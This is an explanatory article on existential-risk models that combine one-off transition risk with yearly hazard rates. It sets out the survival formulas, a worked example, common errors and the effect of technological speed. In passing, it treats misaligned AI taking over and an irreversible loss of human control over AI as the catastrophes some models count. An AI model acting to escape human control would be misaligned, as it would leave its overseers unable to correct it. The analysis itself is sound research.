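# Models of existential risk that combine one-off transition risk with a yearly hazard rate

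## What are transition risk and state risk?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a loss just as complete and permanent. Philosophers and economists who study the risk of such a catastrophe often split it into two parts. Transition risk is the probability that a given move to a new level of technology ends in catastrophe. State risk is the risk that builds up while the world stays at a level. A model that combines the two gives a probability of survival. People use such models to argue about whether technology should advance faster or slower, when it is better to wait, and how long humanity can expect to last. The older models cover technology in general, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers built versions for artificial intelligence (AI), in which the levels are stages of AI ability.

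Mountaineering has both kinds of danger. If the route up a high peak crosses an icefall, blocks of ice may fall on the party during the crossing. The party faces that danger once, whether the climb takes three days or six. But each extra night high up adds another chance of dying from storms or thin air, and a six-day climb exposes the party to them for twice as long as a three-day climb. If the party camps halfway for a week, it remains exposed to storms all week but faces no danger from the icefall during that time.

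The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same comparison to a company developing AI. Climbing each stretch corresponds to training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Each day spent high up corresponds to a day with a model of a given strength in use. The longer the model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.

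### Probabilities and rates

Transition risk and state risk are measured in different units. Transition risk, like the risk of crossing an icefall, is the probability that a single event ends in catastrophe, a number between 0 and 1. If that probability is 2 percent, then on average two of every hundred parties that cross the icefall do not survive. State risk, like the risk from the weather, is measured by a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 2 percent is meaningless without a unit of time, such as "per day" or "per year".

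A hazard rate of 1 percent a month, held for a year, gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within the year, as Gan works out. Adding up the twelve monthly rates gives 12 percent, which is too high because each month's risk applies only to those who survived the months before. If a thousand climbers face this rate, ten die in the first month. The second month kills 1 percent of the remaining 990, which is slightly fewer than ten, and deaths keep falling as the group shrinks. About 886 climbers are alive at the end of the year.

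When monthly hazard rates are low, adding them up gives nearly the right chance of dying within the year. At 10 percent a month, the sum is 120 percent, which cannot be a probability, and the real chance is about 70 percent. The 120 percent is still a valid total hazard, and the chance of survival is calculated from it as e^(-1.2), or about 30 percent.

### Levels and the moves between them

In the models, the camps correspond to capability levels, which are stages of technology or AI ability at which the world stays for some time. The icefalls correspond to transitions from one level to the next.

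A level of technology includes everything about the state of technology that raises or lowers the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the example of a world in which many people can engineer pathogens, but authorities can also detect new diseases easily, develop vaccines and impose quarantines. The hazard rate at a higher level can therefore be higher or lower than at the one before, depending on the balance between new dangers and new protections.

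Real progress does not come in discrete steps, and some models don't assume that it does. Gan lets capability rise continuously from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transition risk accrues per unit of capability gained, so it depends on how far the frontier moves and not on how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a model by the economist Charles Jones that is closer to the stepwise kind. In this "Russian roulette" model, society runs a sequence of risky experiments, each of which could cause an existential catastrophe.

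There is a trap in the bookkeeping here. One can also express transition risk per month, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner do so, treating it as a hazard that grows with the speed of technological development. On that measure a faster world looks more dangerous. But if each experiment carries the same risk at any speed, the faster world has only packed more experiments into the month. A monthly figure for transition risk tells the reader little without the pace that goes with it. (Haste may also make each experiment more dangerous in itself, which is a separate assumption and needs its own defence.)

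### Where the distinction comes from

The usual source for the distinction is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses "state risk" and "step risk" in chapter 14. "Step risk" is another name for transition risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with originating the distinction, but also cites an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013. For further reading, it recommends chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord.

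Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. If nobody learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. Other things equal, this is a reason to leave the exposed state early.

The standard example of transition risk is the first launch of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The danger starts when the transition starts, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition lasts. *State vs. step risk* therefore concludes that there is no presumption for or against postponing or prolonging such a transition. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whether people use it to make the launch safer.

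*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* that the chance of existential catastrophe per century is about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. The second estimate agrees well with different evidence, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species to estimate that the natural hazard rate for humanity is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Rates this low can safely be added up year by year, which gives at most about 1 in 8,700 over a century.

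Some man-made risks are state risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* classes nuclear war and climate change this way because every passing year adds to the chance of each. *State vs. step risk* comes close to equating natural risks with state risks and man-made risks with transition risks. It argues that man-made risks make up by far the larger share of the total and correlate with transitions, so most of the danger probably lies in moving to new states rather than staying put. The correlation is too weak to support this conclusion.

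Any support for the conclusion that most risk is transition risk has to come from the particular numbers. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century and the total from all sources this century at roughly 1 in 6, so most of his total must come from something other than nuclear war. If it comes mostly from AI, and if the danger from AI lies mostly in the first launch, then most risk is transition risk. Someone who expects advanced AI to stay dangerous long after the first launch can accept all of Ord's numbers and still reject the conclusion.

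### Nuclear weapons as a hard case

This disagreement has come up in arguments over the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who treats existential risk as a danger that recurs every century and uses this to question how valuable it is to lower the risk today. Many of the people he criticises believe in a "time of perils", a temporary period of high risk followed by safety. Thorstad replies that they have mostly asserted this without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner repeat his complaint with some sympathy, then defend the idea themselves.

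One answer to Thorstad is that people should argue about the risk per transition rather than the risk per century. To see the appeal, suppose that only one future transition is dangerous, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and that everything else is safe. If the transition has not happened by the start of a century, there is a 20 percent chance that it happens during that century.

The risk in the first century is then 10 percent. For a world that survives that long, the risk is about 9 percent in the second century, 8 percent in the third and 2 percent in the eleventh. The risk falls only because the longer the world lasts, the more likely it is that the one dangerous transition has already happened. A reader who saw only these figures would probably think that civilisation was slowly getting better at safety, and would look for a cause. "One transition, even odds, then safety" describes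 the case completely, but the list of centuries hides this and never reaches a century in which the risk is over.

One objection to the idea of transition risk is that societies are always passing from one state to another, so calling the next change a transition gives no reason to expect safety afterwards. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the danger became permanent, rising and falling as relations between the nuclear powers change. On this view, there is no reason to assume that later technologies will be different.

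The objection is right about nuclear weapons, and someone who prefers to measure risk per transition can accept it without giving up that approach for AI. The objection is also right that the invented case assumed safety would follow the transitions. A model can drop that assumption by adding a hazard rate that continues after the last transition. Much of the disagreement is then about how large this remaining rate is, which the choice between measuring risk per century and per transition does not settle.

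Several technologies clearly pose both transition risk and state risk, though the two sides also tend to talk as if each technology posed only one. In slides for a talk on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk, because there the act of developing the technology poses the danger. But once the laboratory has learned how to make a dangerous virus, that knowledge stays in the world as part of the state of technology, on which state risk in their model depends. AI also poses both risks in Gan's model, where training a stronger system carries one hazard and keeping it in operation carries another. Models combine the two kinds of risk because a model with only transitions would leave out any danger between them, and a model with only a yearly rate would have no place for a danger that people face once and then leave behind.

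To some extent, the modeller chooses how much risk to count as transition risk and how much as state risk. The icefall crossing can also be treated as a state, because the party spends some hours under the ice and a block can fall at any minute. Giving the whole crossing a single probability ignores how the risk is spread over those hours. A model that covers a long enough period can likewise treat several dangerous decades as one event. Either treatment is legitimate, but the modeller has to choose one. If an estimate for "the arrival of advanced AI" already covers the years of the arrival, adding a yearly hazard from AI for those same years counts the danger twice.

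### No recovery, and no second death

These models all treat catastrophe as permanent, but they define the catastrophe differently. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one whose outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition includes a future in which misaligned AI takes over and leaves people alive but powerless for good. The paper itself covers only extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Gan counts an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not kill anyone immediately. A 10 percent risk may therefore refer to different events in different models, so comparing the figures takes some care.

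Treating existential catastrophe as permanent greatly simplifies the mathematics, because a world that has failed never faces another transition. It also means these models do not separately represent disasters that civilisation survives. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and set the economy back by fifty years would count as survival, and the rest of the model would stay the same unless someone changed its later hazard rates by hand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their approach with that of Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who model a catastrophe as a proportional cut in consumption, which a society can survive.

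Every figure in the models is conditional on survival so far. The hazard rate for 2060 is the risk in 2060 for a world that has survived until then, and the risk of the third transition is the risk for a world that survived the first two. Suppose the first transition carries a 50 percent risk and the second 10 percent, with no risk in between. As of today, the chance that the second transition ends the world is 5 percent, because the world has only a 50 percent chance of surviving the first.

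## How is the chance of survival computed?

To survive until a given date, a world has to get through every transition and every stretch of time before it. The survival probability, written S, is the product of the chances of getting through each of these stages. As long as each chance is conditional on survival up to that stage, the calculation is valid even if the dangers are not independent.

### Transitions and years

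The chance of surviving a transition with risk p is 1 - p. A world that faces a transition with a 3 percent risk and then one with a 10 percent risk survives both with probability 0.97 × 0.90, or 87.3 percent.

If the hazard rate is a constant r per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from dividing the time into shorter and shorter periods and multiplying together the chances of surviving each one. For example, if the rate is 0.2 percent a year for 20 years, treating the 20 years as a single period with a 4 percent risk gives a 96 percent chance of survival. Yearly periods give 0.998^20, or 96.075 percent, and monthly periods give 96.0786 percent. As the periods get shorter, the result approaches e^(-0.04), or about 96.0789 percent, where 0.04 is the rate times the number of years.

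If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of survival depends only on the total time, however it is divided. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same mathematics to AI systems working on long tasks, assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the work. A 60-minute task then has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks in a row, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The same rule applies to years at a capability level. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of surviving 20 years is 96.1 percent, and the chance of surviving 40 years is the square of that, 92.3 percent. The half-life is about 347 years, and a world that has lasted that long has an even chance of lasting another 347 years.

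Putting the two kinds of factor together gives the combined formula:

S = (1 - p₁) × (1 - p₂) × ... × (1 - pₙ) × e^(-(r₀t₀ + r₁t₁ + ... + rₙtₙ))

Here p₁ to pₙ are the risks of the transitions that the world makes before the date in question. The starting level has hazard rate r₀ and lasts t₀ years, the level after the first transition has rate r₁ and lasts t₁ years, and so on up to the date.

Actuaries use the same expression for human lifetimes. *General Bounds on Functionals of the Lifetime under Life Table Constraints* (Dupret and Motte, 2026) takes it from a textbook by Kalbfleisch and Prentice and applies it to life insurance. Each person has a continuous mortality rate, plus particular dates that each carry a separate chance of death. For example, the formula exactly fits a patient who has a dangerous operation next March and faces ordinary mortality before and after it.

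### Turning the product into a sum

Products are awkward to compare, and logarithms turn them into sums. Taking the natural logarithm of S and reversing the sign gives the cumulative hazard, H:

H = -ln S = (r₀t₀ + ... + rₙtₙ) + (-ln(1 - p₁)) + ... + (-ln(1 - pₙ))

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of each level's yearly hazard rate times the years spent there, plus -ln(1 - p) for each transition of risk p. The chance of survival is S = e^(-H). Richard Gill's *Lectures on Survival Analysis* builds the whole subject on the fact that hazard adds over successive intervals while survival probabilities multiply.

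For small risks, -ln(1 - p) is close to p. A transition with a 3 percent risk of catastrophe adds 0.0305 to the cumulative hazard, and one with a 10 percent risk adds 0.105. The gap widens for larger risks, with a 50 percent risk adding 0.693 and a 90 percent risk adding 2.30. A transition that is certain to end in catastrophe adds an infinite amount, because no finite hazard brings the chance of survival to zero. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of how long people can live, defines cumulative hazard with the same logarithm and allows p as a substitute only when p is small.

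On this scale, a transition can be compared directly with a period of waiting. The 10 percent transition adds as much hazard as 21 years at 0.5 percent a year. Large risks are also easier to interpret, because every 0.693 of hazard halves the chance of survival. Gan starts from a judgment that a fast takeoff to advanced AI carries a 75 percent risk. That risk cuts the chance of survival to a quarter of what it was, which is two halvings, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

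### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a world passes through three capability levels. It spends 2 years at its present level, where the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year, and then makes a transition with a 3 percent risk. It spends 5 years at the middle level, where the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year, and then makes a transition with a 10 percent risk. Finally, it spends 20 years at the last level, where the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year.

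| Stage | Risk for a world that reaches it | Hazard added | Chance of surviving to the end of the stage | Chance, as of today, that catastrophe comes in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years at 0.2 percent | 0.4% | 0.00400 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 percent transition | 3.0% | 0.03046 | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| 5 years at 0.5 percent | 2.5% | 0.02500 | 94.2% | 2.4% |
| 10 percent transition | 10.0% | 0.10536 | 84.8% | 9.4% |
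| 20 years at 0.2 percent | 3.9% | 0.04000 | 81.5% | 3.3% |
| All 27 years | | 0.20482 | 81.5% | 18.5% |

The combined formula gives the same result. The chance of surviving the transitions is 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873. The hazard over the years totals 0.004 + 0.025 + 0.04 = 0.069, so the chance of surviving it is e^(-0.069), or about 0.933. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.815.

Of the 18.5 percent risk, 3.0 points come from the 3 percent transition, 9.4 from the 10 percent transition and 6.1 from time spent at the three levels. The 10 percent transition contributes less than 10 points because its risk applies only to worlds that survive until just before it, and about 6 percent fail earlier. *Continuous-Time, Discrete-Event Simulation from Counting Processes* (2016) derives this method of dividing total risk among competing causes when some of the risk comes in jumps.

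This division depends on the order of events, although the total does not. If the two transitions swapped places, the chance of survival would still be 81.5 percent. But more worlds would survive long enough to reach the 10 percent transition, so it would account for 10.0 points, the 3 percent transition for 2.6, and time for 5.9. An event is therefore assigned more of the risk if it comes earlier, even if the dangers themselves are unchanged. Cumulative hazard avoids this, because a stage adds the same amount to H wherever it falls.

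The transitions account for about two thirds of the risk in this example by either measure, but their share falls with each further year at the last level. The two transitions together add 0.136 of hazard and the first two levels add 0.029, so state risk equals transition risk once the last level has added another 0.107. At 0.2 percent a year, this takes about 53 years. It takes about 60 years if risk is measured by the chance that each source actually causes a catastrophe, because the hazard in later years applies only to worlds that have survived until then.

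Whether most of the danger lies in the transitions depends heavily on the terminal rate, which is the yearly rate that remains after the last transition. State risk overtakes transition risk in under 11 years if the terminal rate is 1 percent a year, but takes more than five centuries if it is 0.02 percent. Two people who agree on the risk of both transitions can therefore disagree about whether they hold most of the danger, because one of them assumes a higher terminal rate or is looking further ahead.

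### Rates that change over time

A hazard rate is unlikely to stay constant for 20 years. When it varies, we replace the product of rate and years with the integral of the rate over time, which is the area under its curve. If the rate falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.1 percent a year over ten years, it averages 0.3 percent a year, so the integral is 0.03 and the chance of survival is about 97 percent.

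Trammell and Aschenbrenner compute survival this way throughout and call the area under the hazard curve "cumulative risk". In one of their examples, the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and grows by 2 percent a year. Over ten years, this adds 0.0111 to the cumulative hazard, compared with 0.0100 at a constant rate. The same integral works for models in which capability grows continuously and the hazard rate changes with it.

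If the yearly rate changes over time, the conclusions of the worked example can change more than its result. Suppose the rate at the last level starts at 0.2 percent a year and halves every ten years, perhaps because people get better at living with the technology. The 20 years at that level then add 0.022 of hazard instead of 0.040, and the chance of survival rises from 81.5 to 83.0 percent. But state risk now never overtakes transition risk, because the last level can add no more than about 0.03 of hazard, however long the world stays there.

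Often the only available figure is the total risk over a long period, which doesn't show how the risk is distributed within that period. Actuaries face a milder version of this problem, because life tables give the chance of surviving from one birthday to the next but not how the risk of death varies in between. Dupret and Motte describe three conventions for modeling that variation. The first spreads deaths evenly over the year, which implies that the hazard rate rises as the number of survivors shrinks. The second holds the hazard rate constant. The third, named after Balducci, implies a hazard rate that falls during the year.

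These conventions convert Ord's estimate of about 1 in 6 for a century into a risk of 8.3, 8.7 or 9.1 percent for the first fifty years, so the choice among them hardly matters. But all three assume that the risk is spread smoothly over the century. If all of it came from a single transition in the eightieth year, the risk in the first fifty years would be zero, and if the transition came in the thirtieth year, it would be 16.7 percent. For anyone deciding what to do in the next few decades, whether the risk is spread out or concentrated in a transition matters far more than the exact shape of a smooth curve.

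### The product integral

With a varying rate, the combined formula for survival to time t becomes:

S(t) = (product of (1 - pⱼ) over all transitions up to t) × e^(-(area under the rate from 0 to t))

The two kinds of danger may not seem to need such different-looking terms. In *Product Integration*, Gill (2001) also objects to the exponential, because it has no direct interpretation as a probability and gives the wrong answer when extended to events at fixed dates. He instead uses the product integral, which Vito Volterra introduced in 1887. It multiplies very many factors, nearly all of them close to 1, much as an ordinary integral adds very many small terms.

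To apply it to the worked example, we divide the 27 years into short intervals, take one minus the hazard in each, and multiply the results. As the intervals get shorter, each one without a transition contains less hazard, so its factor approaches 1, and the product of these factors approaches the exponential term. The interval with the 10 percent transition contains that 10 percent risk however short it is, so its factor stays at 0.90. In the limit, the chance of survival is the exponential term multiplied by a factor of 1 - p for each transition.

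Gill and Johansen (1987), in *Product-integrals and counting processes*, give this result, a product over the jumps multiplied by the exponential of the smooth part, as one of four equivalent definitions. They later wrote a survey for statisticians, *A survey of product-integration with a view toward application in survival analysis* (Gill and Johansen, 1990). The simple form holds only when the order of multiplication makes no difference, as is always the case with ordinary numbers. A model in which the world could also fall back to an earlier level would need a table of probabilities (a matrix) for each interval. Multiplying matrices in a different order can give a different product, so such a model has to keep track of the order.

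Textbooks define cumulative hazard in two ways, and mixing them can give the wrong survival probability. Gill adds up the plain risks of the jumps, which in the worked example gives 0.069 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.199. The definition with logarithms gives 0.205. Both lead to a survival probability of 81.5 percent if one uses the product integral with the plain sum and the exponential with the logarithmic one. Putting the plain sum into the exponential gives 82.0 percent, which is wrong. Gill and Johansen complain that Dollard and Friedman made essentially this choice for jumps in the main textbook on product integrals, and add that others did too.

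For the small risks in the example, the mistake overstates the chance of survival by half a percentage point. The error is much larger for the high risks that some people assign to advanced AI. Entering a 50 percent transition risk as a hazard of 0.5 gives a 61 percent chance of surviving the transition instead of 50 percent, and entering a 90 percent risk as 0.9 gives 41 percent instead of 10 percent.

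### Transitions at random dates

If the number of transitions is fixed and only their dates are uncertain, the chance of survival is the average of the chances computed for each possible set of dates, weighted by how likely each set is. Dupret and Motte use this method for mortality that jumps at random times.

Uncertainty about when a transition will happen often has little effect on the chance of survival. Suppose the wait at the middle level of the worked example is random and averages 5 years, with the transition having the same chance of arriving each month until it does. The chance of surviving until 20 years after the last transition is still 81.5 percent. Randomness matters more when waiting is itself dangerous. At a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of surviving a fixed wait of 100 years is 61 percent, while the chance of surviving a random wait with the same average is 67 percent,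 because short waits raise the chance of survival by more than long waits lower it.

Comparing survival at a fixed date can make a world look safer because it has delayed a risky transition. If the random wait at the middle level averages 25 years, the chance of surviving until year 27 is 82.0 percent, slightly higher than in the original example, even though this world spends longer at its most dangerous level. The chance is higher because, with probability 37 percent, the wait lasts beyond year 27 and the 10 percent transition has not yet happened. When the two worlds are compared at the same stage, 20 years after the last transition, this world's chance of survival is only 74.3 percent.

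Suppose transitions keep arriving indefinitely at a constant average rate of a per year, whatever has happened before, and each one independently causes catastrophe with probability p. They then have exactly the same effect as adding a × p to the yearly hazard rate. If each transition carries a 5 percent risk and one arrives every five years on average, the added rate is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent a year.

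The chance that a transition arrives in a given month is about 1 in 60, and the chance of two in the same interval becomes negligible as the interval shrinks. One transition in twenty is fatal, so the chance of a fatal one in a given month is about 1 in 1,200, or 1 percent a year. This chance is the same every month, whatever happened before, because arrivals and outcomes are independent of earlier ones. Fatal transitions therefore have a constant hazard rate. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general form of this argument.

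Reliability engineers, who study how machines fail under random shocks, use a more general version of this formula. In *On a terminating shock process with independent wear increments*, both the rate of shocks and the chance that a shock is fatal can vary over time, and the hazard rate at each moment is their product. Transitions every two years with a 2 percent risk each therefore give the same hazard rate as transitions every five years with a 5 percent risk, 1 percent a year. Engineers call this an extreme shock model because only the current shock matters, unlike in a cumulative shock model, where damage from earlier shocks adds up. The existential-risk formula is also an extreme shock model, so narrowly surviving one transition doesn't make the next more dangerous unless the modeller raises the later risks.

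The equivalence depends on transitions arriving at random. If a transition with a 5 percent risk came exactly every five years, there would be ten in 50 years, and the chance of survival would be 0.95^10, or 59.9 percent. Random arrivals at the same average rate give e^(-0.5), or 60.7 percent. The chance is slightly higher because the number of transitions varies. Five transitions leave a 77 percent chance of survival and fifteen leave 46 percent, which average to about 62 percent, more than the 59.9 percent for ten. The difference is negligible when the risks are small. If each transition carried a 50 percent risk, survival over the 50 years would be about seven times as likely with random arrivals as with regular ones, although the chance would still be under 1 percent.

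Treating transition risk as a constant yearly rate also assumes that transitions never run out. Suppose only one transition is still to come, at a random date five years away on average, again with a 5 percent risk. The hazard starts at 1 percent a year, as in the endless series, but after ten years it falls to 0.14 percent for a surviving world, because the transition is probably over by then. The chance of surviving 50 years is 95 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for the endless series. Applying a permanent rate of 1 percent a year to this single transition would put the risk over a thousand years at nearly 100 percent, when it is actually 5 percent.

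So the choice between a list of transitions and a yearly rate is harmless only if one expects the list to go on indefinitely. We cannot determine from the formula whether AI development has a last dangerous step or keeps producing new ones.

### Common errors

Adding the probabilities is the simplest mistake. In the worked example, adding gives a risk of 19.9 percent, but the true risk is 18.5 percent. *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes the annual extinction probability of 0.1 percent from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, and compounds it over 5,000 years. This gives a risk of 99.3 percent, whereas adding would give 500 percent.

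A subtler mistake is to confuse conditional and unconditional figures. Gill contrasts the hazard rate, which is conditional on survival so far, with the density, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time as seen from the start. In year 27 of the worked example, the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year but the density is only 0.16 percent, because 18.5 percent of worlds have not survived to that point.

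When the risks are large, this kind of mix-up can nearly double the computed chance of survival. Suppose a world faces an 80 percent risk and then, if it survives, a 50 percent risk from a later transition. Its chance of surviving both is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. The chance, as of today, that the later transition ends the world is also 10 percent, because the world has only a 20 percent chance of reaching it. A forecaster might well report this as the risk from the later transition. If a modeller then applies it to worlds that have already survived the first risk, the chance of survival comes out at 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent.

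The start date has to be clear for the same reason. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, a statistics textbook, remarks that an analyst who uses a survival curve has to name time zero. The 81.5 percent in the worked example is the chance as of today. For a world that has just come through the 3 percent transition, the chance of reaching the same end point is 84.3 percent. It is higher only because some of the danger is in the past.

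People make related mistakes when they calculate what a safety measure achieves. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations that focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period, and calculations that ignore background risk. The combined formula shows the effect of background risk. Halving the transition risk from 10 to 5 percent raises the chance of survival in the worked example from 81.5 to 86.0 percent, a gain of 4.5 percentage points rather than 5. If the world then had to spend 200 years at the last level, with a risk of 1 percent a year, the same measure would raise the chance from 11.5 to 12.1 percent. The measure reduces the transition risk by the same amount in both cases, but it adds far less to the chance of long-term survival when the other risks are high.

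If a model counts the same danger in both the transition risk and the yearly hazard, we can correct this by converting the transition risk to a cumulative hazard and subtracting the part already counted. For example, the 10 percent for the last transition might come from a survey about catastrophe "during the first five years of advanced AI", when the model already includes a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. A 10 percent risk is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, and the five years account for 0.010 of it. The remaining 0.095 corresponds to a transition risk of 9.1 percent.

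Because repeated transitions can be expressed as a yearly rate, there is another way to count the same risk twice. If someone estimates a rate of 1 percent a year from how often new technologies have brought the world close to disaster, that rate already includes the risk from transitions. Adding them again as separate events, one every five years on average with a 5 percent risk each, doubles the estimated hazard to 2 percent a year. The calculated chance of surviving 50 years then drops from 60.7 to 36.8 percent, although the actual risk has not changed.

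## Does faster or slower progress change the total risk?

In the worked example, the world spends 5 years at the middle level, where the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year. If progress slows and the world spends 10 years there, the cumulative hazard rises by 0.025 and the chance of survival falls from 81.5 to 79.5 percent. If progress speeds up and the world spends 2.5 years there, the chance of survival rises to 82.5 percent. The two transitions add 0.136 of hazard in every case, so speed changes only the hazard that accumulates over time.

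Even if the world passed through the first two levels instantly, its chance of survival would be only 83.9 percent, because it would still face both transitions and 20 years at the last level.

These figures assume that people learn nothing about safety in the extra years, which makes it easier to see the effect of speed alone. If people do learn something, waiting can make the later transitions less dangerous, and this benefit may far outweigh the risk added by the extra years.

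The figures are again for worlds at the same stage, 20 years after the last transition. By a fixed date, a world that leaves one level sooner has spent the extra time at a later level, which may be more dangerous.

### Counting hazard by capability

Capability usually rises gradually, so we can replace the separate levels with an index F that rises continuously, as in the model by Gan. Let v be the speed of progress, in units of capability per year. The hazard rate at any moment is then:

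hazard rate = h(F) + k(F) × v

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the yearly rate from being at capability F. The transition hazard k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed gives a yearly rate. Gan also multiplies this expression by a factor that shrinks as safety knowledge grows, but we can leave it out with safety knowledge fixed.

The cumulative hazard H is the area under this rate over time. In a short time dt, capability rises by dF = v × dt, so dt = dF/v. Replacing dt in the integral gives the accounting identity:

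H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

In the state term, 1/v is the time the world takes to gain one unit of capability. A slower world spends longer at each level, so this term is larger. Speed does not affect the transition term, because a slower world has a lower transition hazard each year but needs more years to gain the same capability, and these two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose capability rises from 0 to 1 in ten years, with a state hazard of 1 percent a year and a transition hazard of 0.10 over the whole rise. The total hazard rate is 2 percent a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.20, and the chance of surviving until capability reaches 1 is 81.9 percent. At half the speed, the total hazard rate falls to 1.5 percent a year, but the rise takes 20 years, so the cumulative hazard increases to 0.30 and the chance of survival falls to 74.1 percent.

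The effect of a slowdown also depends on the level at which it happens. An extra year at a level with a state hazard of 3 percent adds thirty times as much to H as an extra year at a level with 0.1 percent. If the climb must take 20 years, total risk is lowest when the world spends as many of those years as possible at the safest levels and moves quickly through the others.

Gan proves a version of this for an AI company that permanently gives a smaller share of its computing power to capability research. The company then spends longer at every level of capability. If its safety research achieves nothing, the cumulative hazard must rise, and the same is true if the research achieves very little. (A pause can work out differently, because computing power keeps growing while the company waits.)

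The identity depends on two assumptions. One is that h and k depend only on capability, so a given level is equally dangerous whether the world reaches it in 2030 or 2060. The other is that transition hazard is exactly proportional to speed. Most serious disagreements about speed are about one of these assumptions.

### When only the level of technology is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their 2024 draft with a model that has no transition risk. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which rises without limit and passes through each level once. They then ask how the speed of progress affects the chance that the catastrophe never happens.

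The chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the total hazard over the whole future is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero quickly enough as technology advances. If it does, a burst of faster progress always lowers the total, because the world spends less time at each level of technology it passes through during the burst. If it doesn't, the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, with or without the burst.

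The extreme case is a leap, in which technology jumps overnight to where it would have been in, say, ten years. This removes those ten years from the hazard curve and makes everything after them happen ten years earlier. Because the comparison covers the whole future, the removed years are replaced by distant ones when the hazard rate is close to zero, which add almost no risk.

People who live through an acceleration may well see the danger grow, even if it lowers the total risk. Suppose the hazard rate would be 0.1 percent a year for 50 years, then 0.4 percent for another 50, and then zero. If progress skips the first 50 years, the rate quadruples at once, and the chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years rises from 4.9 to 18.1 percent. But the chance of surviving forever also rises, from 77.9 to 81.9 percent.

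On these numbers, someone who cares only about the next 50 years should oppose the leap, while someone who cares about the whole future should welcome it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual association between worrying about the long-term future and wanting delay.

The result applies to progress that stays ahead of its old path. If technology moves ahead for a few years and then returns to that path, the total hazard may rise or fall, depending on whether the level of technology in those years is more dangerous than the one it replaced. A permanent acceleration can do more than a temporary one, because it can sometimes make an infinite total hazard finite, and so make survival possible where it was not.

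Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but the world would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dangerous industrial and biological developments again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

Even if catastrophe is certain eventually, the speed of progress can affect how soon it comes. Suppose the hazard rate would remain 0.01 percent a year at the present level of technology, but more advanced technology would raise it permanently to 1 percent. The chance of surviving forever is zero either way, but the expected time until catastrophe is 10,000 years if technology stays at its present level and about 100 years if it advances quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's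 life expectancy in this way.

#### A ten-year leap

One simulation estimates the benefit of faster progress. Its first year can stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year for the present. The settings are chosen so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year, the Stern Review's figure. The rate rises by 2 percent a year along with technology, then begins to fall about 25 years from now. From today, the simulated world has about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever.

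If technology suddenly advances by ten years, the world skips the 0.0111 of hazard that those years would have added. This raises its chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, or about 1.1 percent in relative terms. The skipped hazard is only about a fortieth of the 0.43 total that lay ahead.

Even this modest gain depends heavily on the assumed rate of 0.1 percent a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change (each about 1 in 1,000 per century) and for natural risks. Together these come to roughly 0.002 percent a year, about a fiftieth of the rate in the simulation. Skipping ten years at that rate would raise a 65 percent chance of survival by about 0.01 percentage points. The paper concludes that state risks of this size are no reason to hurry the arrival of superintelligent AI.

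Most of Ord's estimate of total risk for this century comes from other sources. If those risks come from the arrival of new technologies, they belong in the transition term, which faster progress doesn't change. The argument for faster progress is therefore strongest for people who think existing technologies already put the world in serious danger.

### Technologies that do not speed up together

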